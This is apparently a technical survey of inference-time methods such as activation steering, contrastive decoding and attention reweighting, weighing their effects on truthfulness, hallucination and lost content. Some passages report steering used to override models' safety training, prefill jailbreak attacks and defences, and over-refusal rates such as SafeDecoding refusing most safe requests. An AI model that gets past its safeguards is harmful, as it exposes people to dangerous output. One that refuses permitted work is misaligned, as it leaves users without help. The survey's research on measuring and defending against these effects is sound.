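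The bound on helpfulness is also looser than the table suggests. In the paper's results, c is at most 0.5. With c = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the bound stays above the model's original accuracy until r reaches about 2.8, so the theorem is consistent with weaker steering leaving accuracy unchanged or improving it, as ITI did on MMLU. For any one question, the bound holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely tokens, which is 80% when T is 10.

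### Side effects on 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured whether steering shifts unrelated behaviour at random or in a consistent direction. They studied 67 behaviours, including giving examples, disclosing uncertainty and refusing strictly. They used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and built a vector for each behaviour from the difference between average activations.

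About 50 of the vectors on each model reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. Ong and colleagues applied each of these at five strengths to 96 prompts, from "Book me a flight" to borderline harmful requests, and kept to strengths that left the text fluent. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength, then averaged the slopes across prompts. These averages form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry shows how much steering the row's behaviour changes the column's.

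Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. Some effects were much larger, such as on Gemma 3 4B, where steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points and for initiative by 0.90.

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. It runs from terse answers to ones that explain more, give more examples and take more initiative. Steering towards many different behaviours therefore also changes how much the model elaborates.

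The effects were also close to linear, which is evidence against the idea that weak steering has almost no side effects. If the side effects had been random noise that grew with the square of the strength, the average slopes would have been close to zero, because the strengths ranged from negative to positive.

How steering affects a pair of behaviours can depend on which one the developer targets. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing the two vectors wouldn't reveal this difference, because their similarity score is the same whichever one the developer uses. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

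Ong and colleagues tested whether the dominant pattern arose because the judge simply preferred long answers. Length accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the matrix, and the pattern explained slightly more of the variance after they adjusted each score for answer length. Overlap between the 67 definitions can't be the main cause either, because the strongest pattern in the judge's scores on text from the unsteered models explained only about 10% of the variance. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although that control covered just a few cases.

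The study's main weakness is its reliance on a model judge. A second judge from another model family ranked answers very similarly (a correlation of 0.93), but two language models can share a bias. In a small human check, one of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours, and the judge met the agreement standard, set in advance, on only four behaviours. The scores also don't measure how many correct facts an answer contains. A fall in "example generation" suggests lost content, but the missing examples might have been wrong or irrelevant.

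Ong and colleagues cite a paper by Cho and others, first titled "A Concise Agent is Less Expert", as evidence that making a model more concise can make it seem less expert. The revised version, *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), leaves out "concise", "short" and "detailed" because it asks for answers of equal length. It sets the style with a system prompt, such as "Please be friendly in your response", and uses steering vectors only to try to correct the side effects.

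The revised study is still useful because length can't easily explain its results. Across eight models, a language model judge compared answers in 13 requested styles with neutral answers of about the same length. Asking for friendliness made six of the models seem less professional in everyday conversation, and asking Llama 3.1 8B to be curious made its replies less informative. Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost qualities with prompts, steering vectors and two kinds of fine-tuning. All four methods often moved the affected quality in the right direction, but commonly weakened the requested style. Adding a second steering vector to restore a quality that the first one reduced may therefore weaken the first one's intended effect.

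### Truthfulness gains with little measured loss

Some newer methods report large gains in truthfulness while the share of informative answers stays near its original level. One of the most impressive is A-LQR, which Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, borrowed from control engineering. An ordinary steering vector gives every activation the same push, including those that already point the right way. A-LQR measures the activation's component along a direction v of length one, compares it with a target β, and adjusts the push to the shortfall:

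h′ = h + (β − v·h)Kv.

The matrix K comes from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for steering a system towards a target. The method minimises a total penalty on the remaining distance from the target and the size of the pushes. To calculate K, Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer of the model as a linear function, which lets them predict how a push at one layer will affect later ones. They calculate K once in advance and reuse it for every token.

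The table shows their *TruthfulQA* and MMLU results without and with A-LQR.

| Model | True | Informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.6% → 73.2% | 96.1% → 92.7% | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.4% → 65.8% | 97.4% → 96.7% | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.2% → 80.8% | 96.4% → 94.4% | 78.8% → 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57.0% → 86.8% | 97.0% → 97.6% | 82.8% → 75.4% |

These gains don't come from abstaining. On Qwen2.5 32B, at least 86% of the informative answers were true with A-LQR, compared with at most 59% without it. An older method, ActAdd, did much worse on Gemma 2 2B, where 67.9% of answers were true, but the share of informative answers fell to 86.8% and the MMLU score fell to 35.3%.

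Skifstad and colleagues measured informativeness with the same yes-or-no judge as Dalili and colleagues, and it passed about 96% of the answers before any steering. The informativeness column rules out a large rise in empty answers, but the answers may still have lost some content, because such judges miss partial losses.

MMLU accuracy fell by more than seven points on both Qwen models, which also had the largest gains in truthfulness. MMLU is a fair check because Skifstad and colleagues didn't use it to tune the method. When they used A-LQR to reduce toxic language, the same two models lost less than one point, so the larger drop seems to come from the truthfulness vector or its strength. One possible explanation is that *TruthfulQA* consists of questions whose familiar answer is wrong, so a vector learned from them may partly make the model reject familiar answers. That would help on *TruthfulQA*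 and hurt on MMLU, where the familiar answer is usually right. Testing the vector on ordinary factual questions would help to settle this.

Smaller studies can't rule out a loss of informativeness. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports higher truthfulness without substantial harm to general abilities on two small models. But it used only 81 *TruthfulQA* questions, split between building the vector and testing it. Even if all 81 had been test questions, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the study could easily miss a moderate loss of informativeness.

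### Steering refusal and the assistant role

Developers also steer models to refuse harmful requests, which risks over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests too. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, each ideally tied to one recognisable concept. The developer finds a feature linked to refusal and holds it at a high value, which works much like adding a steering vector.

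On Llama 3.1 8B, higher steering values made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, but it also refused more safe ones and scored lower on benchmarks. Steering with either of two features had these effects, but one feature preserved benchmark scores better for the same improvement in refusals. A poor choice of steering direction can therefore lower benchmark scores further without improving refusals.

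Steering can stop a model from refusing without making its replies helpful, and this is easy to miss. Skifstad and colleagues used A-LQR to try to override the safety training of five models. On Gemma 2 9B, it removed every stock refusal phrase from the replies to 104 harmful requests, yet a classifier counted only 14% of the replies as harmful compliance. Many of the others neither refused nor addressed the request, which the paper calls "benign non-refusal". That is welcome when the request is harmful, but if a developer used similar steering to reduce over-refusal, a count of refusal phrases, such as Goyal and Daumé's, would show complete success even if many users got unhelpful replies.

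Activation capping tries to limit the damage by setting a minimum instead of adding a constant push. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the paper behind the jailbreak tests that Anthropic described in January, uses a direction v that runs from other characters towards the model's ordinary assistant role. With a threshold τ, the rule is

h′ = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0).

If the activation's component along v is below τ, the rule raises it to τ. Otherwise, it leaves the activation unchanged. The best setting set τ to the 25th percentile of a large sample of activations and applied the rule to eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B. This setting cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It was chosen using those same measures, so the results may be slightly too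 favorable.

None of the four benchmarks measures how much a model includes in an open answer. The paper found that models drifted away from the assistant role when users disclosed emotional distress or asked for a specific authorial voice. Capping is therefore likely to affect responses to these users, even when their requests are legitimate. The emotional intelligence benchmark may detect some of the damage to conversations about distress, but none of the four would detect whether capping makes a novelist's narrator sound like an assistant.

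The threshold may also work better in some languages than in others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that a threshold set on English activations would alter the model's default state in all thirty other languages studied, but not in English. The intervention could therefore change even routine replies in those languages without lowering scores on English benchmarks.

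## Do the gains of contrastive decoding come from the contrast?

Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time with a handicap, such as a blurred picture, and favours the tokens whose scores fall most. But most versions also include a rule that excludes unlikely tokens, and this rule can lower error rates without any contrast. The most careful studies, which tested small open models on pictures, suggest that the best-known version owes its gains mainly to that rule and to a general bias towards answering "Yes". Some newer versions may do better.

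### One token choice, step by step

If z is a token's logit in the normal run and z* is its logit in the worse run, its new score is

(1 + α)z − αz* = z + α(z − z*).

Each token therefore gets a bonus proportional to how much its logit fell in the worse run. Suppose the model is about to name the object on the counter in the earlier example of a kitchen with a kettle but no fruit. The logits below are invented, and α is 1.

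| Token | Normal logit | Normal probability | Logit with a noisy picture | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 4.2 | 54% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| kettle | 4.0 | 44% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| violin | 0.5 | 1% | −6.0 | 7.0 |

The subtraction puts "kettle" ahead of "fruit", as intended, but "violin" now has the highest score because its logit fell furthest. Developers prevent this with an adaptive plausibility constraint, which keeps a token only if its normal probability is at least β times that of the most likely token. With the common setting of β = 0.1, the cutoff here is 5.4%, so the constraint removes "violin". "Kettle" then has a probability of 83% and "fruit" 17%.

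The contrast helped because the noise lowered the logit of "kettle" by 2.0 and that of "fruit" by only 0.2. If the noise had lowered both equally, the contrast would have left their relative probabilities unchanged, and if it had lowered "fruit" more, the contrast would have made the mistake more likely. The method therefore works only if the worse run lowers the logits of true content more than those of false content.

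When tokens are sampled at random, the constraint alone changes the output. Removing unlikely tokens makes the output more like greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A paper that compares contrastive decoding with plain sampling may therefore be measuring the benefit of less randomness.

### How the methods build the worse run

The first four methods in the table are for models that take images as input, and the last is for text. Their descriptions, except for the last, follow the setups in *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing the first four.

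| Method | The worse run |
|---|---|
| VCD | The picture has random noise added to it |
| ICD | A misleading instruction tells the model that it is "a confused objects detector" |
| SID | After the early layers, the model keeps only the parts of the picture that received the least attention |
| AvisC | The model keeps only the parts of the picture that attract unusually strong attention |
| DoLa | The software reads predictions from earlier layers of the same run |

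For safety, the worse run can use a prompt that encourages harmful answers, or a copy of the model fine-tuned to give them.

### A push towards "Yes"

Much of the early evidence for these methods came from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "Yes" for exactly half the questions. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compares greedy decoding with and without contrast on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The table shows two of POPE's subsets, one using photographs from COCO and the other using harder questions about photographs from GQA.

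| Measure | Greedy | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| COCO "Yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| GQA accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| GQA "Yes" answers | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% |

Both methods made the model answer "Yes" more often on both subsets. This helped on COCO, where it had answered "Yes" too rarely, and hurt on GQA, where it had already done so too often. The bias arose because the model, when given a noisy picture, answered "Yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions. Subtracting this worse run therefore raised the score of "Yes" almost regardless of what the picture showed.

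Yin and colleagues then tried two tricks unrelated to detecting hallucinations. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. The second trick was more accurate than VCD in all nine combinations of three models and three COCO subsets.

They also tested the plausibility constraint without any contrast. In one example, LLaVA is asked about a phone that isn't in the picture, and sampling produces the wrong answer, "Yes", 8.8% of the time. The constraint's cutoff is 9.1%, a tenth of the probability of "No", so it removes "Yes" and the model always answers "No".

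On the GQA questions, across the same three models, the constraint alone raised accuracy over plain sampling by an average of 1.4 percentage points. VCD, which includes the constraint, raised it by 2.0, SID by 1.2 and ICD by 0.9. Yin and colleagues say that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains, but here it accounts for about 70% of VCD's gain. The shift towards "Yes" may explain some of the rest, since the models said "Yes" too rarely on several of these subsets.

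Greedy decoding gives a cleaner test of the contrast, because the most probable token always passes the constraint. In captions by LLaVA, adding VCD to greedy decoding raised CHAIRs from 21.6% to 25.4%, and adding SID raised it to 24.9%. Both methods also lowered scores on three other benchmarks.

### Constant, greedy and noise controls

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) is a follow-up that examined the models' internals and added stricter controls. It tested VCD, ICD and SID on LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B.

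Bendre and colleagues first tested, on LLaVA only, whether the contrast separates right answers from wrong ones. Of 9,000 POPE questions, LLaVA answered "Yes" correctly to about 3,450 and wrongly to about 260. For each of these answers, they measured how far the contrast moved the log-odds of "Yes". A selective method would push the wrong answers away from "Yes" and leave the right ones alone. The second column below gives the chance that the method ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

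| Method | Ranks the wrong answer as more doubtful | Average shift, wrong answers | Average shift, right answers | Wrong answers pushed towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 52% | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 64% | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 69% | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD made almost every wrong answer more confident. ICD pushed in the right direction, but only by 0.17. The model's median lead for "Yes" was 3.16, so a push of that size would rarely change the answer. SID pushed wrong answers in the wrong direction, towards "Yes", though less strongly than it pushed right ones.

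The probable reason is that the worse run still contains information about whether the object is in the picture. Simple classifiers trained on that run's activations could predict this fairly well, and with ICD, which doesn't alter the picture, they did about as well as on the normal run. Subtracting one run from the other therefore cancels much of the information that a correction would need.

To check that the test was sensitive enough, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift from a classifier that predicted whether the object was present. This shift scored 88%, so the test can detect a selective method.

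Their second control replaced the contrast with a constant added to the score of "Yes" on every question. The best constant reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.89% for SID and 85.04% for both VCD and ICD. They tuned this constant on the same questions, which slightly inflates its accuracy. Another version, which needed no tuning on the answers, replaced each method's shifts with their average. Accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48% for VCD and from 85.89% to 86.43% for SID, and fell by 0.11 points for ICD. The variation in the shifts from question to question, the only part that could carry information about the picture, therefore made VCD and SID less accurate.

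For captions, the main controls were greedy decoding and the constraint alone. The table gives CHAIRs on 500 images, with β = 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

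Greedy decoding, which needs no extra computation, had the lowest error rate on every model. VCD did four to five points worse than its constraint alone on all three models, so its contrast added errors. SID did slightly better than its constraint alone on LLaVA, but this may be chance, since the standard error of a single run is about two points.

The last control, run on LLaVA, kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random noise of about the same size. CHAIRs was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 51.5% with noise matched to SID. On this model, noise improved on plain sampling at least as much as SID did.

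Bendre and colleagues conclude that the contrast carries no signal specific to hallucination. That fits the evidence on VCD but is too strong for SID. They point out that whether an answer was wrong explained less than 3% of the variation in SID's shifts, but this figure would be low for any method because only 7% of the "Yes" answers were wrong. By a rough calculation, the figure would be only about 16% even for their artificial shift.

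Their own caption data also show that SID weakly favors real objects. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, it raised the scores of real objects more than those of invented ones on all three models. On LLaVA, it raised the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowered the scores of 61% of the invented ones. The paper emphasizes the objects that ended up in the captions, where most of the invented ones had been boosted. That sample is biased, because a boost makes a token more likely to end up in the caption.

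The study also does not establish how much informativeness is lost. It reports CHAIR without object recall, so greedy decoding could have scored better partly by mentioning fewer objects. Its only check on overall quality is LLaVA-Bench, where a single language model judge preferred greedy decoding to sampling for all three models. VCD lowered object recall in the earlier comparison by Shi and colleagues, so it may well lose content without removing errors. All three models are small, and CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object.

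### Measuring the contrast directly

Chen and colleagues agree that benchmark scores mix up the contrast with the constraint and the bias towards "Yes". Their answer, published in November 2026, is to measure the contrast on its own. *CONCOR* shows the model 2,000 photographs and asks which of five objects is visible. One object is present and four are absent, including some that often appear in similar scenes. The benchmark takes the logits of the five answer letters from both runs before any constraint applies. For a real object g and an absent object h, it calculates

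(z_g − z*_g) − (z_h − z*_h).

This is how much the contrast increases the real object's lead when α = 1. In the kitchen example, it is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 for "kettle" over "fruit". *CONCOR* averages it over the absent objects and over five orderings of the options. "Yes" is not one of the options, so a general bias towards "Yes" can't raise the score.

The results for LLaVA-1.5 7B differ sharply between methods:

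| Measure | Plain sampling | VCD | ICD | SID | AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in lead | – | −0.029 | 0.393 | 1.279 | 3.254 |
| Questions with an improvement | – | 41.6% | 93.6% | 74.7% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy, α = 1 | 71.1% | 69.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy, α = 3 | 71.1% | 63.3% | 83.2% | 77.2% | 87.2% |

VCD, ICD and SID rank in the same order here as in Bendre and colleagues' selectivity test, so the two studies' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. The contrast carries almost no useful information in VCD and some in SID.

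The table also shows why a higher α helps some methods and hurts others. α multiplies every adjustment, good or bad. At α = 1, ICD corrected 135 wrong answers and made 8 right ones wrong, so strengthening its adjustments mostly helped. SID corrected 288 but made 81 right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell at the higher α.

AvisC and SID had the largest average improvements on all four models tested, but ICD's contrast favoured absent objects on both sizes of InstructBLIP. ICD cut accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8% on the larger model.

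*CONCOR* measures accuracy under sampling and has no greedy control. If the worse run ranks the options in the same order as the normal run but with smaller differences between them, the contrast only widens the normal run's differences. When the model already preferred the real object, sampling would then pick a wrong option less often, but greedy decoding would have given the same answer without any contrast. Some of the gains in the table could come from this effect. Comparing greedy accuracy with and without each contrast would show how much.

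Better choices between five options don't necessarily make better captions. Chen and colleagues also ran the methods on the AMBER captioning benchmark.

| Method | Captions with hallucinations | Object mentions that are invented | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 46.4% | 10.6% | 50.7% |
| VCD | 46.4% | 10.5% | 51.5% |
| ICD | 40.2% | 8.9% | 51.5% |
| SID | 39.0% | 8.0% | 52.2% |
| AvisC | 48.0% | 10.7% | 52.3% |

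SID and ICD reduced errors without lowering coverage, so the reduction didn't come from mentioning fewer of the relevant objects. This is the best result for contrastive decoding in either study, although greedy decoding might match it. AvisC, which did best on the five-option questions, slightly raised the error rates.

One possible reason is that contrast changes the whole caption, not just the object names. All the methods made captions more descriptive, and Chen and colleagues tested how that affects later text. They gave LLaVA the same opening sentence followed by neutral or colourful filler that named no new objects. After the colourful filler, 31.7% of the continuations contained an invented object, compared with 20.0% after the neutral filler. But the continuations also contained more objects overall (195 against 135), and the share that were invented barely changed (24.1% against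 23.7%). The captions had more errors mainly because they included more objects, which would count as a failure under CHAIRs alone.

### Long factual answers

DoLa applies contrastive decoding to text. It assumes that factual knowledge shows up more strongly in a model's later layers, so it favours tokens whose scores rise between an earlier layer and the last one. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compared DoLa with greedy decoding on six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Greedy decoding is the right baseline because any gain over it can't come from making token choices less random.

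Cheng and colleagues used three tasks of increasing length: *TruthfulQA*, lists of five achievements by a computer scientist, and long descriptions from 120 LongFact prompts. For the descriptions, they report precision and Recall@128, the number of true facts divided by a target of 128. DoLa changed precision by between −0.5 and +0.4 percentage points and recall by between −1.1 and +0.7. On the lists, the number of correct achievements out of five never changed by more than 0.06. In these tests, DoLa removed little content but also few errors. They used a standard implementation with one choice of layers, so a tuned version might do more.

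Other methods in the comparison did change the answers, but their effects on content differed greatly. Self-reflection gives the model several of its own earlier answers and instructs it to write a new one from the reliable facts. Integrative Decoding also starts with several answers, but puts each in a separate prompt that repeats the question. At each step, it adds up each candidate token's log-probabilities across the prompts and picks the token with the highest total, which favors claims that appear in most of the answers. Cheng and colleagues describe this as somewhat like the opposite of contrastive decoding, because it adds predictions instead of subtracting them. The table shows the results for GLM-4 9B.

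| Method | Correct achievements out of five | LongFact precision | Recall@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.44 | 87.2% | 62.7% |
| DoLa | 1.41 | 86.9% | 61.6% |
| Self-reflection | 1.34 | 88.7% | 36.8% |
| Integrative Decoding | 1.81 | 89.2% | 66.4% |

Self-reflection gained 1.5 points of precision but lost 25.9 points of recall, so about 41% of the correct facts disappeared. It would have looked like an improvement if only precision had been measured. A yes-or-no judge of informativeness wouldn't have revealed a problem on *TruthfulQA* either, since it passed 98.1% of the method's short answers, slightly more than with greedy decoding.

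A fixed format can also hide the loss. On Llama 3 8B, self-reflection raised the number of correct achievements from 1.28 to 1.62 when the prompt required five items, which left the model little room to shorten its answer. But it lowered LongFact recall from 70.7% to 46.1%.

Integrative Decoding raised both precision and recall on all six models, with recall gains of 1.9 to 11.4 points, so its higher precision can't come from saying less. Some of the recall gain could still come from padding. With four earlier answers, the method also took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding on Llama 3.

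### Contrastive decoding against harmful output

Safety researchers have built the two runs in several ways. *TERM* (2026) describes ROSE, which subtracts the model's output under a reversed safety prompt. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) trains one prompt to make the model refuse harmful requests as much as possible and another to draw out harmful answers, then contrasts the results. Since neither of these runs is the ordinary model, the refusing prompt could itself cause over-refusal.

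Banerjee, Tripathy and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, use a harmful model instead of a harmful prompt. They fine-tune a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions and answers. While the original model answers, they add a steering vector built from safe examples, then subtract a distribution that includes the harmful copy's preferences. If M is the steered model's probability for a token and U is the harmful copy's, the formula that Banerjee, Layek and colleagues give in *SAFEINFER*, the published version, amounts to

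M − λ max(M, U)/Z,

where λ sets the strength and Z makes the subtracted terms add up to one. Tokens that the harmful copy favours more than the steered model does lose the most.

Suppose the only options are "Sure" and "Sorry", and the steered model gives them probabilities of 55% and 45%, while the harmful copy gives them 95% and 5%. With λ = 0.5, the scores become 0.21 and 0.29, so the model refuses. If the steered model had given them 90% and 10%, "Sure" would still have scored much higher. The harmful copy strongly favors "Sure" for nearly every request, so its probabilities don't distinguish a bomb recipe from a question about killing a Python process. Only the steered model can supply that distinction, and a harmless request for which it already gave "Sorry" a substantial probability could easily become a refusal.

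On Llama 2 7B Chat, SafeInfer cut the share of harmful answers from 20.0% to 2.7% on AdvBench requests and from 49.1% to 3.6% on HEx-PHI requests. Most of the reduction came from the subtraction. SafeInfer without the steering vector cut the rates to 1.9% and 5.5%, while the vector alone cut them only to 14.6% and 23.6%.

The preprint also has a small table of side effects, which includes SafeDecoding, a method that boosts the tokens of safety warnings.

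| Model and method | Over-refusal on *XSTest* | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 17.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat with SafeInfer | 20.1% | 46.5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat with SafeDecoding | 80.3% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.2% | 62.0% |
| Mistral 7B with SafeInfer | 5.2% | 61.6% |

SafeInfer's measured losses were small on both models. SafeDecoding made Llama 2 refuse most of the safe requests, but the model's MMLU score fell by only 1.2 points, so a developer who relied on MMLU would have missed these refusals. The table has no over-refusal figure for the subtraction alone, and neither column measures how useful the answers were.

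*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) used contrastive decoding to defend Llama 3.1 8B against attackers who write the start of the model's answer. The attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and the model kept its scores on utility benchmarks. The paper's summary does not include an over-refusal rate.

Contrast can also make a model refuse less. Self-CD, from *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024), compares runs with and without a safety prompt and subtracts the difference, which lowers the scores of refusal tokens. Because it does this for every request, it also weakens justified refusals. AdaCD, from *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), chooses between adding and subtracting the difference.

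AdaCD compares the model's ordinary run with one under the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" If both runs have the same top token, and the ordinary run is nearly as confident in it as the refusing run, AdaCD boosts refusal. Otherwise it suppresses refusal, so in effect the model keeps only its confident refusals. AdaCD does this only for the first few tokens, which largely determine whether an answer becomes a refusal.

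Each cell in the next table gives the average share of safe requests that the model refused, followed by the share of malicious ones.

| Model | No intervention | Self-CD | AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% / 99.3% | 19.9% / 91.5% | 16.6% / 99.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% / 99.7% | 36.5% / 94.5% | 33.0% / 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.8% / 99.4% | 8.7% / 93.4% | 7.9% / 99.7% |

Self-CD reduced over-refusal partly by making the model less cautious in general. AdaCD left the refusal rate on malicious requests almost unchanged, so its comparison with the unmodified model is nearly matched. It removed about half of Llama 3's false refusals. These rates don't measure whether the answers that replaced refusals were useful.

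They also don't show that AdaCD needs the contrast to decide which tokens to boost. A fixed bonus or penalty on words such as "Sorry", chosen by the same rule, might work as well, just as a constant did on POPE. The main comparisons by Banerjee and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues don't include that control.

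## Does attention reweighting remove errors or only shorten answers?

Attention reweighting can both remove errors and shorten answers, and it is often unclear from published results how much it does of each. The most thoroughly controlled captioning study combined a trained add-on with an inference-time penalty, and all the shortening came from the add-on. The penalty alone did not change caption length, but it removed few errors. Nearly all the evidence on lost content comes from small open models that describe photographs. For text models, researchers have measured fluency and relevance but not coverage.

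### What the other tokens lose

An attention head's weights add up to 100%, so a head can attend more to one part of the input only by attending less to the rest. Suppose a model is halfway through describing a picture of a kitchen, and the second column below shows how one head divides its attention (the numbers are invented). Reweighting multiplies the weight on the picture by 3 or by 20, then divides every weight by the new total.

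| Part of the input | Original | Picture × 3 | Picture × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening tokens and system message | 60% | 50% | 21% |
| Picture | 10% | 25% | 69% |
| User's question | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Caption so far | 10% | 8% | 3% |

If the chosen tokens start with a share S of the attention and the multiplier is m, the weight on every other token is divided by 1 + (m − 1)S. This divisor is 1.2 in the third column and 2.9 in the fourth. Developers often get the same result by adding a constant B to the chosen tokens' attention scores before the model converts the scores into weights, in which case m = e^B.

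The opening tokens carry little information, so reducing the model's attention to them probably does little harm. The question and the caption so far matter more. A model that attends less to what it has already written may lose track of it. This could be why captions generated with PAI, the image-boosting method mentioned earlier, kept repeating that the scissors were on a table.

Other methods suppress whole attention heads instead of boosting tokens. SPIN, for example, identifies heads that attend little to the image at each step and reduces their influence on the next word, which also suppresses whatever else those heads contribute.

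Software can also use the attention weights as a warning sign without changing them. If the model is about to name an object while barely attending to the picture, the software lowers the scores of object words.

### The LLaVA head study

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* treats a drop in attention to the image as a warning sign of hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 7B captioned 200 photographs, and the study ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how much their attention to the image dropped around invented objects. It then switched off candidate heads one at a time, measured how the probability of the invented words changed, and selected the 32 heads with the largest effect.

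These heads feed an inference-time controller. At each step, it calculates g, the average share of attention that the 32 heads give to the picture. The logit of every object word then becomes

old logit + λ min(0, g − θ),

with θ = 0.08 and λ = 10. If g is 0.05, each object word loses 0.3. The largest possible penalty is 0.8, which cuts the odds of an object word against other words by a little more than half.

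The controller applies the same penalty to every object word, so it can only make the model less likely to name an object at that moment, and can't help it choose "kettle" over "fruit". It removes errors selectively only if the heads attend less to the picture before invented objects than before real ones.

The study also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the same 32 heads. Unlike the controller, the adapter isn't an inference-time intervention. Each training pair ranked a human-written caption above the model's own caption, which contained invented objects. The human captions were shorter, so the adapter learned brevity as well as accuracy.

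The table shows the results on 400 other photographs.

| Version | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Words | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 | 78% |
| Controller only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 | Not reported |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 | Not reported |
| Adapter and controller | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 | 70% |

The controller alone lowered CHAIRs by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.3). Its effect on CHAIRi was not significant (p = 0.21), with an interval from a 3.9-point fall to a 0.8-point rise. The captions were no shorter, so the fall in CHAIRs can't be explained by shorter answers. But without a recall figure, we can't tell whether the controller replaced invented objects with real ones or with padding.

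The full method did more than omit objects at random. If correct mentions fell in proportion to recall, it removed about half of the invented mentions and a tenth of the real ones. But plain truncation would probably also have done better than random omission.

One control tested whether the choice of heads mattered. On 200 photographs, the adapter on the selected heads had a CHAIRs of 10.0%. An adapter trained the same way on random heads from the same layers had a CHAIRs of 40.0%, no better than the unmodified model. So the selected heads have unusual influence over the captions. But the control compared only error rates, so these heads may just be the ones through which training can most easily shorten a caption.

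### Why equal token limits did not equalise length

The study then gave every method the same limit of 64, 80 or 128 new tokens and added SPIN and VCD, the contrastive method that uses a noisy picture, to the comparison. Each cell lists CHAIRs, CHAIRi and the average number of words.

| Method | 64 tokens | 80 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 28.0% / 10.7% / 49.5 | 36.5% / 13.8% / 60.8 | 51.3% / 17.9% / 84.2 |
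| SPIN | 30.3% / 12.2% / 48.8 | 36.8% / 14.2% / 58.4 | 47.5% / 17.9% / 78.2 |
| VCD | 29.0% / 13.0% / 48.8 | 38.5% / 14.8% / 60.4 | 51.0% / 19.5% / 84.0 |
| Controller only | 26.8% / 10.5% / 49.3 | 31.0% / 14.1% / 62.1 | 49.3% / 17.3% / 83.9 |
| Adapter only | 22.3% / 9.4% / 28.4 | 26.5% / 10.4% / 27.6 | 22.3% / 9.5% / 45.0 |
| Adapter and controller | 21.5% / 9.1% / 27.9 | 23.0% / 9.6% / 29.6 | 21.5% / 9.2% / 43.7 |

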